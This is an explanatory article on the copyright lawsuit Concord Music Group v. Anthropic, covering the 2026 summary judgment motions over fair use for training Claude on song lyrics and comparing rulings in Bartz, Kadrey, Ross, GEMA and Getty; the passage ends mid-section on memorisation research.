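# Concord Music Group v. Anthropic: the summary judgment dispute over training Claude on song lyrics

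## The lawsuit, the two motions and the law they turn on

*Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit in the federal district court in San Jose, California. Three groups of music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic in October 2023 for copying the lyrics of 499 songs to train Claude, its family of language models, and for letting Claude reproduce those lyrics to users. In 2026 both sides asked Judge Eumi Lee to decide the central issue, whether fair use covers what Anthropic did, without a trial. Fair use is the defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Lee heard argument on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

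### The parties, and where the copies arise

The plaintiffs are eight companies from three groups: Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO. A commercially released song usually carries two copyrights, one in the sound recording and one in the composition, which covers the music and the words. The lawsuit concerns only the words, not melodies or recordings. Record labels deal in recordings, while publishers sign songwriters, own or control the rights in their compositions, grant licences and pass on royalties. Publishers also license lyrics separately. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' licences to lyric databases such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply search engines like Google, and to services such as Spotify and Genius. The plaintiffs also license lyrics for karaoke, sheet music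 and greeting cards.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021, as Judge William Alsup noted in his June 2025 *Order on Fair Use* in a separate lawsuit by book authors against the company.

Assembling the text to train a language model produces copies at several points. Programs called web crawlers download pages to the developer's servers. The developer can also use collections that others have scraped, such as Common Crawl and The Pile, and the publishers allege that Anthropic did both. Engineers run the raw pages through software that extracts the main text and discards menus and footers, then select the sets of text on which a given model will train. Each of these steps can create another copy. In training, the model receives a passage piece by piece and predicts each next piece, while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct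 continuation more probable. A model trained on the same text many times may become able to repeat it word for word, even though the weights do not hold a list of songs. Developers then refine the model on example conversations and on human ratings of its answers. If the model's response to a user contains a song's words, that response is another copy. The publishers sue over both the copies on Anthropic's servers, which the lawyers call input, and the lyrics in Claude's answers, which they call output.

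### From Nashville to San Jose

The publishers filed their complaint on 18 October 2023 in Nashville, in the federal court for the Middle District of Tennessee. About a month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case is still running. Anthropic replied that the Tennessee court had no jurisdiction over it and that the case should be moved to another court if it wasn't dismissed. Months later, the publishers filed a motion asking about the status of their injunction request, according to the docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). Judge Waverly Crenshaw issued his opinion on the dispute over jurisdiction and venue on 24 June 2024, and the Northern District of California received the case two days later. The move changed the governing precedents, because a district judge in California must follow the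 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, while Tennessee belongs to the Sixth.

In August 2024 the publishers renewed their request before the California court, asking that Anthropic stop using their lyrics to train new models and keep its guardrails, the measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted lyrics. The parties settled the guardrails request in an agreement that Judge Lee approved on 2 January 2025. Anthropic must maintain its existing guardrails and apply them consistently to new models and products. If lyrics still get through, the publishers can raise the matter with Anthropic and then with the court, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client memorandum, *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

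Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) describes the guardrails as measures "by which Anthropic asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". It does not acknowledge that Universal's claims about outputs were sound, although Universal presented it that way. Both sides reserved their rights, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. The agreement did not address how the guardrails bear on liability.

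Judge Lee refused the remaining request, to stop training on lyrics, on 25 March 2025. A party that wants a preliminary injunction has to show that it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later compensate for. The publishers argued that they were losing control of their songs and their reputation, and that Anthropic's free use weakened their position in licensing talks. Judge Lee found that the complaints about reputation mostly concerned Claude's outputs, which the January agreement had already dealt with. Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025) quotes her at length on licensing. She wrote that the publishers had not identified any deal that they had lost or been forced to renegotiate on worse terms. By their own evidence, the market for AI training licences had grown during the lawsuit. She reasoned that if other developers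 were buying such licences, a court could calculate the loss and award damages.

The breadth of the requested injunction also counted against the publishers. It would have covered the songs in the complaint and possibly hundreds of thousands of others, and the publishers could not say how many. Judge Lee called the scope "elusive and poorly defined", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports.

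She expressly left fair use open, so the refusal does not indicate how she will rule on it. It does show what kind of proof she found missing in early 2025, and the publishers have since had the chance to look for it. On the day of the refusal, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered Anthropic to hand over a statistically significant sample of Claude prompts and answers. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*, the sample had to come from records between September 2023 and March 2024 and include exchanges from both before and after the complaint. The two sides had also disagreed over how to search those records for song titles. Anthropic wanted only exchanges in which the title and the word "lyrics" appeared within five words of each other, while the publishers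 wanted any exchange that contained both, and the magistrate judge set the limit at twenty words.

Meanwhile the list of claims shrank, grew back and shrank again. The publishers had started with four:

- direct infringement, meaning that Anthropic itself copied their lyrics;
- contributory infringement, meaning that it knowingly helped its users to copy them;
- vicarious infringement, meaning that it profited from copying by users which it could have stopped;
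- removal of copyright management information, such as a song's title, author and owner, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed three of the publishers' claims, leaving only direct infringement, but gave the publishers permission to amend. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims because the publishers had pointed only to unidentified users who might ask Claude for lyrics. The publishers filed an amended complaint in April. Anthropic again moved to dismiss the three claims, but on 6 October 2025 Judge Lee let all of them go ahead.

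The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) gives Judge Lee's reasons. The publishers now alleged that Anthropic learned of particular requests for lyrics each time its own guardrails caught one, which she found was enough to suggest knowledge. They also alleged that Anthropic earns money whenever a customer submits such a request, and again when Claude answers it. On the DMCA claim, they alleged that Anthropic's founders had compared two extraction programs, jusText and Newspaper, and preferred Newspaper because it removed copyright notices more thoroughly. Anthropic said the allegations about its guardrails were false, but a judge has to accept a complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage, and Judge Lee replied that Anthropic could contest them later. The order therefore establishes that the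 publishers had a case to argue, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic knew.

The publishers dropped two of the revived claims, contributory and vicarious infringement, in April 2026. Anthropic says they did so the night before its main brief was due.

### What each side wants the judge to decide

The publishers moved first, on 23 March 2026, for partial summary judgment. Summary judgment is a ruling without trial; "partial" means that it would settle some issues and leave others for later. They want two rulings:

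1. That Anthropic committed *prima facie* direct infringement of all 499 works in suit. (*Prima facie* here means that the elements of infringement are present, before the judge considers any defence.) The publishers must show that they own or control valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied the songs. They say that it reproduced the lyrics in training, and that through Claude's outputs it reproduced, distributed and displayed them and prepared derivative works, meaning adaptations.
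2. That none of this copying, whether in training or in outputs, is fair use.

A complete win for the publishers would not end the case, because their motion does not cover the DMCA claim or the amount of any damages. In a footnote, they also acknowledge that Anthropic has raised "a long list of additional affirmative defenses", which they consider meritless but do not ask Judge Lee to reject now.

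On 20 April, Anthropic filed a combined opposition to the publishers' motion and motion of its own, which it corrected two days later. Its requests go further than the publishers' because it wants judgment on every claim. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), an item from a site that tracks AI copyright cases, describes these requests. Anthropic asks the judge to hold that training Claude on the lyrics is fair use. It argues that if anyone directly infringes through Claude's outputs, it is the person who types the prompt. It says that the DMCA claim fails because the publishers have not shown that anyone removed copyright information. It also seeks judgment on the contributory and vicarious claims, even though the publishers have abandoned them, and a judgment on the merits would normally prevent the publishers from bringing those claims again,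 which they may be free to do if they only withdraw them.

The abandoned claims also helped delay the hearing from 15 July to October. In April, Judge Lee, on her own initiative, paused this case and two related ones for 90 days: the publishers' second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, and a suit by the music company BMG. Anthropic had asked for a pause only in the second suit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026), a post on a law blog, gives two reasons for the pause: complications from the publishers' attempt to withdraw the claims and the need to coordinate the three cases.

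| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Publishers file their motion, in redacted form |
| 30 March | Two groups of music and publishing organisations submit briefs for the publishers |
| 20 April | Anthropic files its cross-motion and opposition (corrected 22 April) |
| 29 April | Four groups, among them copyright professors and technology associations, submit briefs for Anthropic |
| 17 August | Publishers file their reply |
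| 8 September | Anthropic files its reply |
| 22 September | Fuller public versions of both motions appear |
| 21 October | Judge Lee hears argument |

The March motion is heavily redacted. It also mostly supports its assertions by citing numbered entries in a companion document, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Moving Separate Statement in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), so readers often find a conclusion and an entry number instead of the evidence. The September refiling, which PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) lists beside the original, is the better text to consult.

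A bigger problem than the redactions is that lawyers wrote these filings to argue for their clients, and even the labels are part of the argument. The publishers' companion statement sets out 218 "undisputed facts", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), but "undisputed" is the publishers' own word. The publishers say that Anthropic added its guardrails only after they sued, while Anthropic says that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The two sides disagree even more about Anthropic's purpose. The publishers write that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics "precisely so the model could respond to queries for those lyrics". Anthropic argued in September, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026), that it had wanted a large and varied body of text and that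 "Lyrics were collected only as a byproduct of assembling that set".

### Summary judgment and the burden of proof

Disagreements like these can prevent summary judgment, which a judge may grant only if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles the requesting party to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it either way on the evidence. The judge does not decide which witness to believe. She considers each motion separately and interprets the evidence in favour of the side opposing it. Both motions can therefore fail, in which case the disputed facts go to trial.

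Fair use is better suited to summary judgment than most defences. Whether given facts amount to fair use is largely a question of law, and the Ninth Circuit has long allowed judges to decide it before trial when the material facts are not in dispute. Each side therefore argues to Judge Lee that the material facts are undisputed and that it should win on them.

The publishers have the burden of proving ownership and copying, and Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use because it is a defence, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). The publishers can defeat the defence by showing that Anthropic lacks evidence for something it must prove. To win its own motion, Anthropic needs evidence so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it. In March 2025 the publishers had to prove irreparable harm, and gaps in the evidence about licensing counted against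 them. Similar gaps could now count against Anthropic.

### The four factors

Congress set out the fair use test in section 107 of the Copyright Act. The section gives examples of purposes that may qualify, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and lists four factors for a court to consider.

1. **The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.** Judge Lee has to decide whether Anthropic used the lyrics for a further purpose or in a different character from the original's, which lawyers call transformative use, or used them to supply people with lyrics.
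2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing, and song lyrics are plainly creative.
3. **The amount taken.** The publishers say that Anthropic took all or nearly all of each lyric, so the question is whether its purpose justified taking that much.
4. **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** Here the dispute covers sales of lyric licences, sales of licences for AI training, and competition from songs that people write with Claude.

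The Supreme Court has told judges to weigh the four fair use factors together in light of copyright's purposes, so a side that wins three of them does not necessarily win the case. The statute assigns no weights to the factors, so judges can disagree on similar facts. For the fourth factor, the judge considers both the effect of Anthropic's own copying on the market and what would happen to the market if such copying became widespread. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district applied the factors to AI training within days of each other, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, and disagreed about the fourth.

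## What earlier courts decided about training AI on copyrighted works

Judge Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Both cases concerned books, and both judges found that training a language model on them was highly transformative (Levi, Chiruvolu and colleagues, *Fair Use and AI Training*, 2025). Anthropic therefore has two favourable rulings from Judge Lee's district. But neither judge had evidence that the model gave users substantial passages of the plaintiffs' work, and the publishers say Claude did this with their lyrics.

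### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: the training copies and the pirated library

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from three pirate collections: Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Later it spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand, and its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put all the files in a central library that it meant to keep "forever", and engineers picked sets of books from it to train particular models.

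According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic copied each chosen book when it assembled and cleaned a training set, and again when it converted the words into number sequences for the model to process. The plaintiffs argued that the finished model also held a compressed copy of each book. Alsup accepted this for the purposes of the motion, and even assumed that the models could recite books almost word for word if their output wasn't filtered. He still held that training was fair use, so on his reasoning a model's ability to repeat a text doesn't by itself defeat the defence.

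The authors argued that training a model is like training a person to write, and that they should be able to refuse the use of their books for it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. People read books, remember them and use what they learned to write new ones, and he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them each time. The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted their books for the quality of the writing. Alsup agreed, but replied that copyright doesn't protect methods of composition, and that Claude had not given the public any one book's creative elements. On the fourth factor, the authors feared a flood of competing books, which Alsup compared to the result of teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also held that authors have no legal right to a market in licences for training, even if such a market could develop.

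Alsup ruled differently on the pirated library because he treated it as a separate use. Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train models, and that every copy made along the way served that purpose. Alsup relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court told courts to look at what a copier does with a work, not what the copier intends. Anthropic had not trained on every book it pirated. It also kept books after deciding never to train on them again, and hundreds of engineers could access them for other purposes. Alsup concluded that Anthropic had built a general research library, which people normally pay for, and that planning to train on some of the books did not excuse taking all of them.

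An older case about the oil company Texaco gave him a model for this. Texaco's scientists had used journal articles in a central library, in personal collections at their desks and occasionally in the laboratory, and the New York courts had considered each use separately. Alsup did the same with Anthropic's files:

- For the **training copies**, he found that every factor except the nature of the works favoured Anthropic.
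- For the **scans of purchased books**, he found fair use on the narrower ground that one digital file had replaced one paper book and nobody outside the company received it.
- For the **pirated library copies**, he found that all four factors went against Anthropic, since each download took the place of a sale.
- For **other copies made from the library but not used in training**, he declined to rule for Anthropic because the evidence was too thin.

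Alsup also doubted that anyone could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when it was for sale, even if they used it immediately to train a model and then deleted the file. His decision did not rest on this point. The first suit describes crawled web pages and ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, so the remark does not directly apply to it. The separate-use reasoning would help the publishers more if they could show that Anthropic kept scraped lyrics for purposes other than training.

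Alsup's remarks about outputs bear more directly on the lyrics. The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Software between the model and the public filtered the answers, and Alsup compared it to the limits Google placed on how much of a book a searcher could read in Google Books. If users had seen infringing text, he wrote, the authors "would have a different case", and they remained free to bring one. He returned to the absence of infringing outputs under the third factor, where it made copying whole books more reasonable, and again under the fourth. The publishers can argue that three of his four findings on training depended on there being no infringing outputs, which is not the case here. But he did not explain how such outputs would change the result, or whether they would affect whether the training was lawful or count only as separate infringements,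 so the publishers can't say that he would have ruled for them.

Anthropic had resisted stating which copies it used for which models, and it had taken back a spreadsheet showing the make-up of its training sets. Alsup counted every such gap in the evidence against the company, which had the burden of proof in that case, as it does in the lyrics case.

Anthropic settled before the trial over the pirated library. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the $1.5 billion settlement was approved in July 2026, and presents it as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, since Alsup had already held the training lawful and the remaining claims concerned piracy. Because of the settlement, the Ninth Circuit never reviewed his reasoning on training.

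### *Kadrey v. Meta*: a win on a thin record

Thirteen writers of novels, plays, memoirs and other books sued Meta over training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries, online repositories that offer copyrighted works for free download. Meta had also trained the models further to stop them from memorising and repeating certain texts, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). This seems to have worked, since testers got no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. As in the lyrics case, both sides asked for partial summary judgment on fair use.

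Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, held that the first factor, the purpose of the use, favoured Meta because its use was highly transformative. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or instruction, whereas Meta used them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write computer code. The second factor favoured the plaintiffs. He reasoned that because Meta's showing on the first factor was so strong, the plaintiffs "needed to win decisively on the fourth factor" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*).

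In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors mainly argued that Llama could reproduce pieces of their books and that Meta's copying had cost them licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria found that the pieces were too small to matter and that the law didn't entitle the authors to those fees. He was more interested in market dilution, the theory that a mass of AI-made books could reduce sales of human ones, but the authors had offered almost no evidence for it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) describes him as ruling for Meta reluctantly. He also remarked that training on copyrighted works would probably be illegal in most cases, but the remark was not needed for the decision and is not binding.

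Chhabria said he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so the ruling covers only these thirteen writers, who in his view had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one. *Kadrey* is therefore an awkward precedent for Anthropic. The company can cite the finding on the purpose of Meta's use, but the publishers can answer that they have brought the evidence of harm that the writers lacked, which decided the case. Whether they have is a question under the fourth fair use factor.

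The two judges also disagreed about pirated sources. Alsup considered the library separately from the training, while Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and so took the purpose of the training into account when judging them. His ruling didn't resolve every issue about the downloads. The authors also accused Meta of distributing pirated books while downloading them, through file-sharing software that uploads as it downloads, and Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* lists the case as active, with other copyright claims proceeding.

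Within days of the fair use ruling, Chhabria also rejected the authors' DMCA claim over copyright notices that Meta had stripped from the books. The DMCA forbids removing such information to conceal or assist infringement. He reasoned that if the copying was fair use, there was no infringement to conceal. Anthropic faces a similar claim over the lyrics, so on this reasoning a fair use win could help it there too.

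### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: training a competitor

The publishers' best American precedent involves a smaller and older technology. Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, prints short summaries called headnotes above each court decision and links each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court decisions.

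Ross hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, and the writers labelled each passage as a great, good, topical or irrelevant answer. The writers and a subcontractor used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labelled "great" were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question. Ross used the memos to train its program to recognize which passages answer which questions, so it benefited from matching that Westlaw's editors had already done.

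Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters on 11 February 2025. He found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse it. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts that he had largely refused summary judgment in 2023 because of disputed facts, then reconsidered. The second and third fair use factors favored Ross, since headnotes involve little creativity and Ross's users never saw them. The first and fourth favored Thomson Reuters and decided the case. Ross had used the headnotes to build a service that competed with Thomson Reuters's own. Bibas also wrote, in a passage quoted by Ballard Spahr (2025), that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough to count as harm. Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown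 that such a market would be unharmed.

Bibas counted the potential market for training licences against the developer, while Alsup held that copyright owners had no right to that market. The difference follows partly from the first fair use factor, under which judges consider whether the use is transformative. If a judge finds that it is, they may say that the owner was never entitled to charge for it. Otherwise, they are likely to treat the lost licence fee like any other lost fee.

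Ross appealed on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether its use of them was fair. The hearing on 11 June 2026 was the first in a federal appeals court over AI training and fair use, according to Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. On 29 September a panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, unanimously upheld the ruling. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the panel's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had charged prices similar to Westlaw's and run advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms had switched. The panel held that Ross's use was not fair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar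 purpose.

Mills reads the decision much more broadly, as a rule that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The panel summarized its holding more narrowly, basing it on direct competition and similar purpose. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's tool was not generative AI, because it wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing court decisions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court deliberately set generative AI aside, but adds that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately.

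Jahner lists two other differences between the Ross case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material. The first difference helps the publishers, because lyrics get stronger protection than legal summaries. The effect of the second depends on which uses of Claude the judge compares with Ross's product. Helping a user with a spreadsheet does not replace anything people buy lyrics for, but answering a request for the words of a song may provide the same service as a lyrics site.

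The Third Circuit may still reconsider the decision. Ross had until 3 November to seek a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). It has since asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

### Lyrics in Munich, and a contrary view in London

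On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The case concerned nine well-known German songs, among them Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced their lyrics in reply to simple prompts.

The court found two infringements. The first was storing the lyrics in the models. ChatGPT's answers matched lyrics so long and distinctive that the court ruled out coincidence and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. In its view, a song that anyone can retrieve with a simple prompt is fixed in the model's weights, and this counts legally as a copy even though the weights are only numbers. The second was displaying the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for this, but the court held OpenAI responsible because it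 had chosen the training data and built the models, and the prompts had done little to shape the answers. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the person who types the prompt.

OpenAI also relied on the exception in German and European law for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception can cover assembling a set of training texts, but held that it does not cover storing whole lyrics in the finished model, because that copy goes beyond analysis and interferes with the owner's ability to exploit the work. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

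A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of model weights in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under English law because its weights did not store the photographs used in training. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and it later received permission to appeal the ruling on the weights. The two courts applied different statutes and considered different evidence; in Munich, the main proof that the model contained the songs was ChatGPT's near-verbatim answers.

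The facts of the Munich case are the closest to those in San Jose, but its legal test differs the most. German law has no general fair use defence, so the court did not have to weigh a transformative purpose against market harm. Alsup assumed the same kind of memorisation that the Munich court found, but he reached the opposite result on training because American law allowed him to consider the purpose of the copying.

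### The decisions compared

None of the American judges had before them a generative model that supplied its users with the plaintiffs' works.

| Case | Works | Type of system | Infringing outputs shown | Evidence of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, training | Books | Generative | None alleged | Competing books and lost training licences assumed, but legally irrelevant | Fair use |
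| *Bartz*, pirated library | Books | Stored files, not a model | Not applicable | Each download replaced a sale | Not fair use; settled |
| *Kadrey* | Books | Generative | No more than 50 words of any book | Too little | Fair use |
| *Ross* | Legal headnotes | Search tool, not generative | None | Direct competition; potential market for training data | Not fair use; upheld on appeal, rehearing sought |
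| *GEMA* | Lyrics of nine songs | Generative | Yes | No fair use weighing of market harm | Infringement; open to appeal |

### Which decisions Judge Lee must follow

None of these decisions binds Judge Lee. Alsup and Chhabria sat in the same district, but trial judges there do not have to follow one another. The Third Circuit's decisions bind trial judges only in its three states and the US Virgin Islands. Foreign judgments do not bind American courts on American copyright law. Judge Lee can adopt any of their reasoning that persuades her, and she will probably take the Third Circuit's seriously because it is an appeals court.

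When the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, neither of the courts whose decisions bind the judge in this case, the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, had done so. She must therefore reason from binding decisions about older technology. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that search engines could copy whole photographs to make the thumbnails that point users to the originals. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), it allowed companies to copy software to learn how to make their own products compatible with it. *Doe v. GitHub*, an appeal to the Ninth Circuit over computer code, is relevant to the DMCA claim because it concerns the removal of copyright information.

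Both sides can cite the search engine cases. Some of the images in *Perfect 10* came from websites that had pirated them, but Google copied them incidentally while indexing the whole web. Anthropic can compare that to collecting lyrics among billions of other pages. The publishers can reply that a thumbnail leads people to the original, while a full lyric in a chatbot's answer gives them little reason to look for it.

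Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about how to classify copies made on the way to a final product, and the software cases raise the same problem. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that in *Sega* the Ninth Circuit had looked only at the ultimate use. Alsup disagreed. He noted that Accolade had bought its game cartridges and copied them solely to learn the requirements for compatibility, so there was only one purpose to consider. Judge Lee must follow *Sega*, but she is free to reject Alsup's reading of it. If she looks mainly at the finished product, Claude's many other abilities will weigh heavily in favour of the training copies. If she considers each use separately, she could approve the training and still find that supplying lyrics to users is not fair use.

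Judge Sidney Stein in New York may rule on training before or soon after she does, because summary judgment motions are pending before him in the combined copyright litigation against OpenAI. Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade group for copyright owners, filed a brief in that case in October urging him not to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. The group argues that training is not transformative and that *Warhol* has seriously weakened the older fair use decisions that AI companies rely on. That argument is harder to make in San Jose, where the search engine and software cases bind the judge unless she finds them clearly irreconcilable with the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Warhol*.

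## Deciding whether lyrics were copied and who is responsible for Claude's outputs

Fair use excuses infringement, so Judge Lee first has to decide whether there was any. The publishers must show that they own or control the copyrights, that the lyrics were copied, and that Anthropic did the copying. Anthropic hardly disputes that it made the training copies, but it disputes responsibility for the lyrics in Claude's answers because it says its users make those copies.

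### Ownership and the training copies

Ownership should be the easiest step. If an owner registers a copyright within five years of publication, courts presume the copyright is valid, and the defendant has to produce evidence against it. A company with an exclusive licence can also sue over the rights it holds, which is why the publishers refer to songs they "own or control".

Concord Music Group (2023) alleged in the original complaint that Anthropic built its models by "scraping and ingesting massive amounts of text from the internet", including lyrics. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic has since admitted training at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the publishers' works. The publishers say that Anthropic never sought a licence and doesn't deny that its training data included their lyrics.

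For the remaining songs, up to 399 of them, the publishers need more than that admission. Anthropic's own account of its methods helps them. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company argued that it could not build a general-purpose model without gathering nearly everything written on the public web, and that lyrics are free online. A collection that broad is unlikely to have missed hundreds of published songs. Claude's answers are further evidence, since a model that can recite a whole lyric was almost certainly trained on it.

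In a brief opposing the first injunction request, Anthropic (2024) also called the songs "an infinitesimally small fraction" of the trillions of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. That may matter for fair use, but it does not rebut the claim of copying, because courts compare what a defendant took with the plaintiff's work, and Anthropic allegedly took whole lyrics.

Anthropic also can't easily blame anyone else for the training copies, because its own staff ran the crawlers, chose the datasets and trained the models. If Judge Lee rejects fair use for training, only the other defences Anthropic has pleaded could prevent a ruling that it infringed.

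### What the publishers' output test can prove

To show that Claude reproduced their songs, the publishers had investigators ask it for the lyrics. Concord Music Group reports in the motion that Claude gave verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 works in suit when asked directly, and often named the song too. At least some of this testing dates from 2023, the year Anthropic released Claude to the public. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), Anthropic says in BMG's separate suit that all six of BMG's examples come from a declaration the publishers' investigator made in 2023.

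The investigators also tried indirect requests and requests for adaptations. The publishers say Claude reproduced their lyrics in response to dozens of these, sometimes when nobody had specifically asked for the lyrics. To calculate success rates, a judge would also need to know how many of these requests failed, and how many tries each of the 499 songs took.

Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor and the publishers' expert, compared Claude's answers with the lyrics and found "substantially verbatim overlap". His opinion adds little where Claude repeated a song almost word for word, because anyone can see that by comparing the two texts. It could matter more for answers that mixed a lyric with other words.

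A plaintiff who has no direct evidence of copying can ask the court to infer it from similarity, and if two works are "strikingly similar", the court can rule out independent creation. The publishers cite *Ambrosetti v. Oregon Catholic Press*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, for this rule. The rule fits their evidence well, because no one supposes that Claude came up with hundreds of existing lyrics by chance. The Munich court also inferred copying from ChatGPT's answers.

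The test is therefore good evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on the songs and that the versions the investigators used could recite them. But the investigators were trying to get lyrics, so their results can't show how often other people asked for them or received them. The publishers also chose which songs to sue over. If they favoured songs that Claude recited well, we can't infer from the perfect score how it would have done on the more than 20,000 songs in the second suit.

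In January 2024, Anthropic wrote that the publishers had "no evidence that anyone other than themselves" had entered prompts that produced their lyrics, and that typical users don't ask Claude for existing lyrics. The publishers have since obtained records of Claude's conversations. They say these show Claude giving lyrics to users who wanted a translation, chords, homework help, an article designed to rank well in search engines, or a new song on some topic.

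Anthropic's present answer is narrower. According to PayAuthors' summary of its motion, Anthropic says that the publishers' own agents prompted *many* of the outputs the publishers flag. Ordinary users may have prompted others. Estimating how many would require a representative set of conversations, such as the sample that the magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to produce.

The frequency matters less here than it will for market harm, because one unlawful copy of a song is enough for infringement and the statutory damages for a song do not increase with the number of copies. So if the investigators' outputs count, the publishers can prove their case on all 499 songs without showing that any member of the public asked for one.

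### How much text models memorise

Recent research on books makes the test result easier to believe. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models continued passages from books word for word. They found that even the largest models had not memorised most books, but that one version of Meta's Llama had memorised a few famous ones almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

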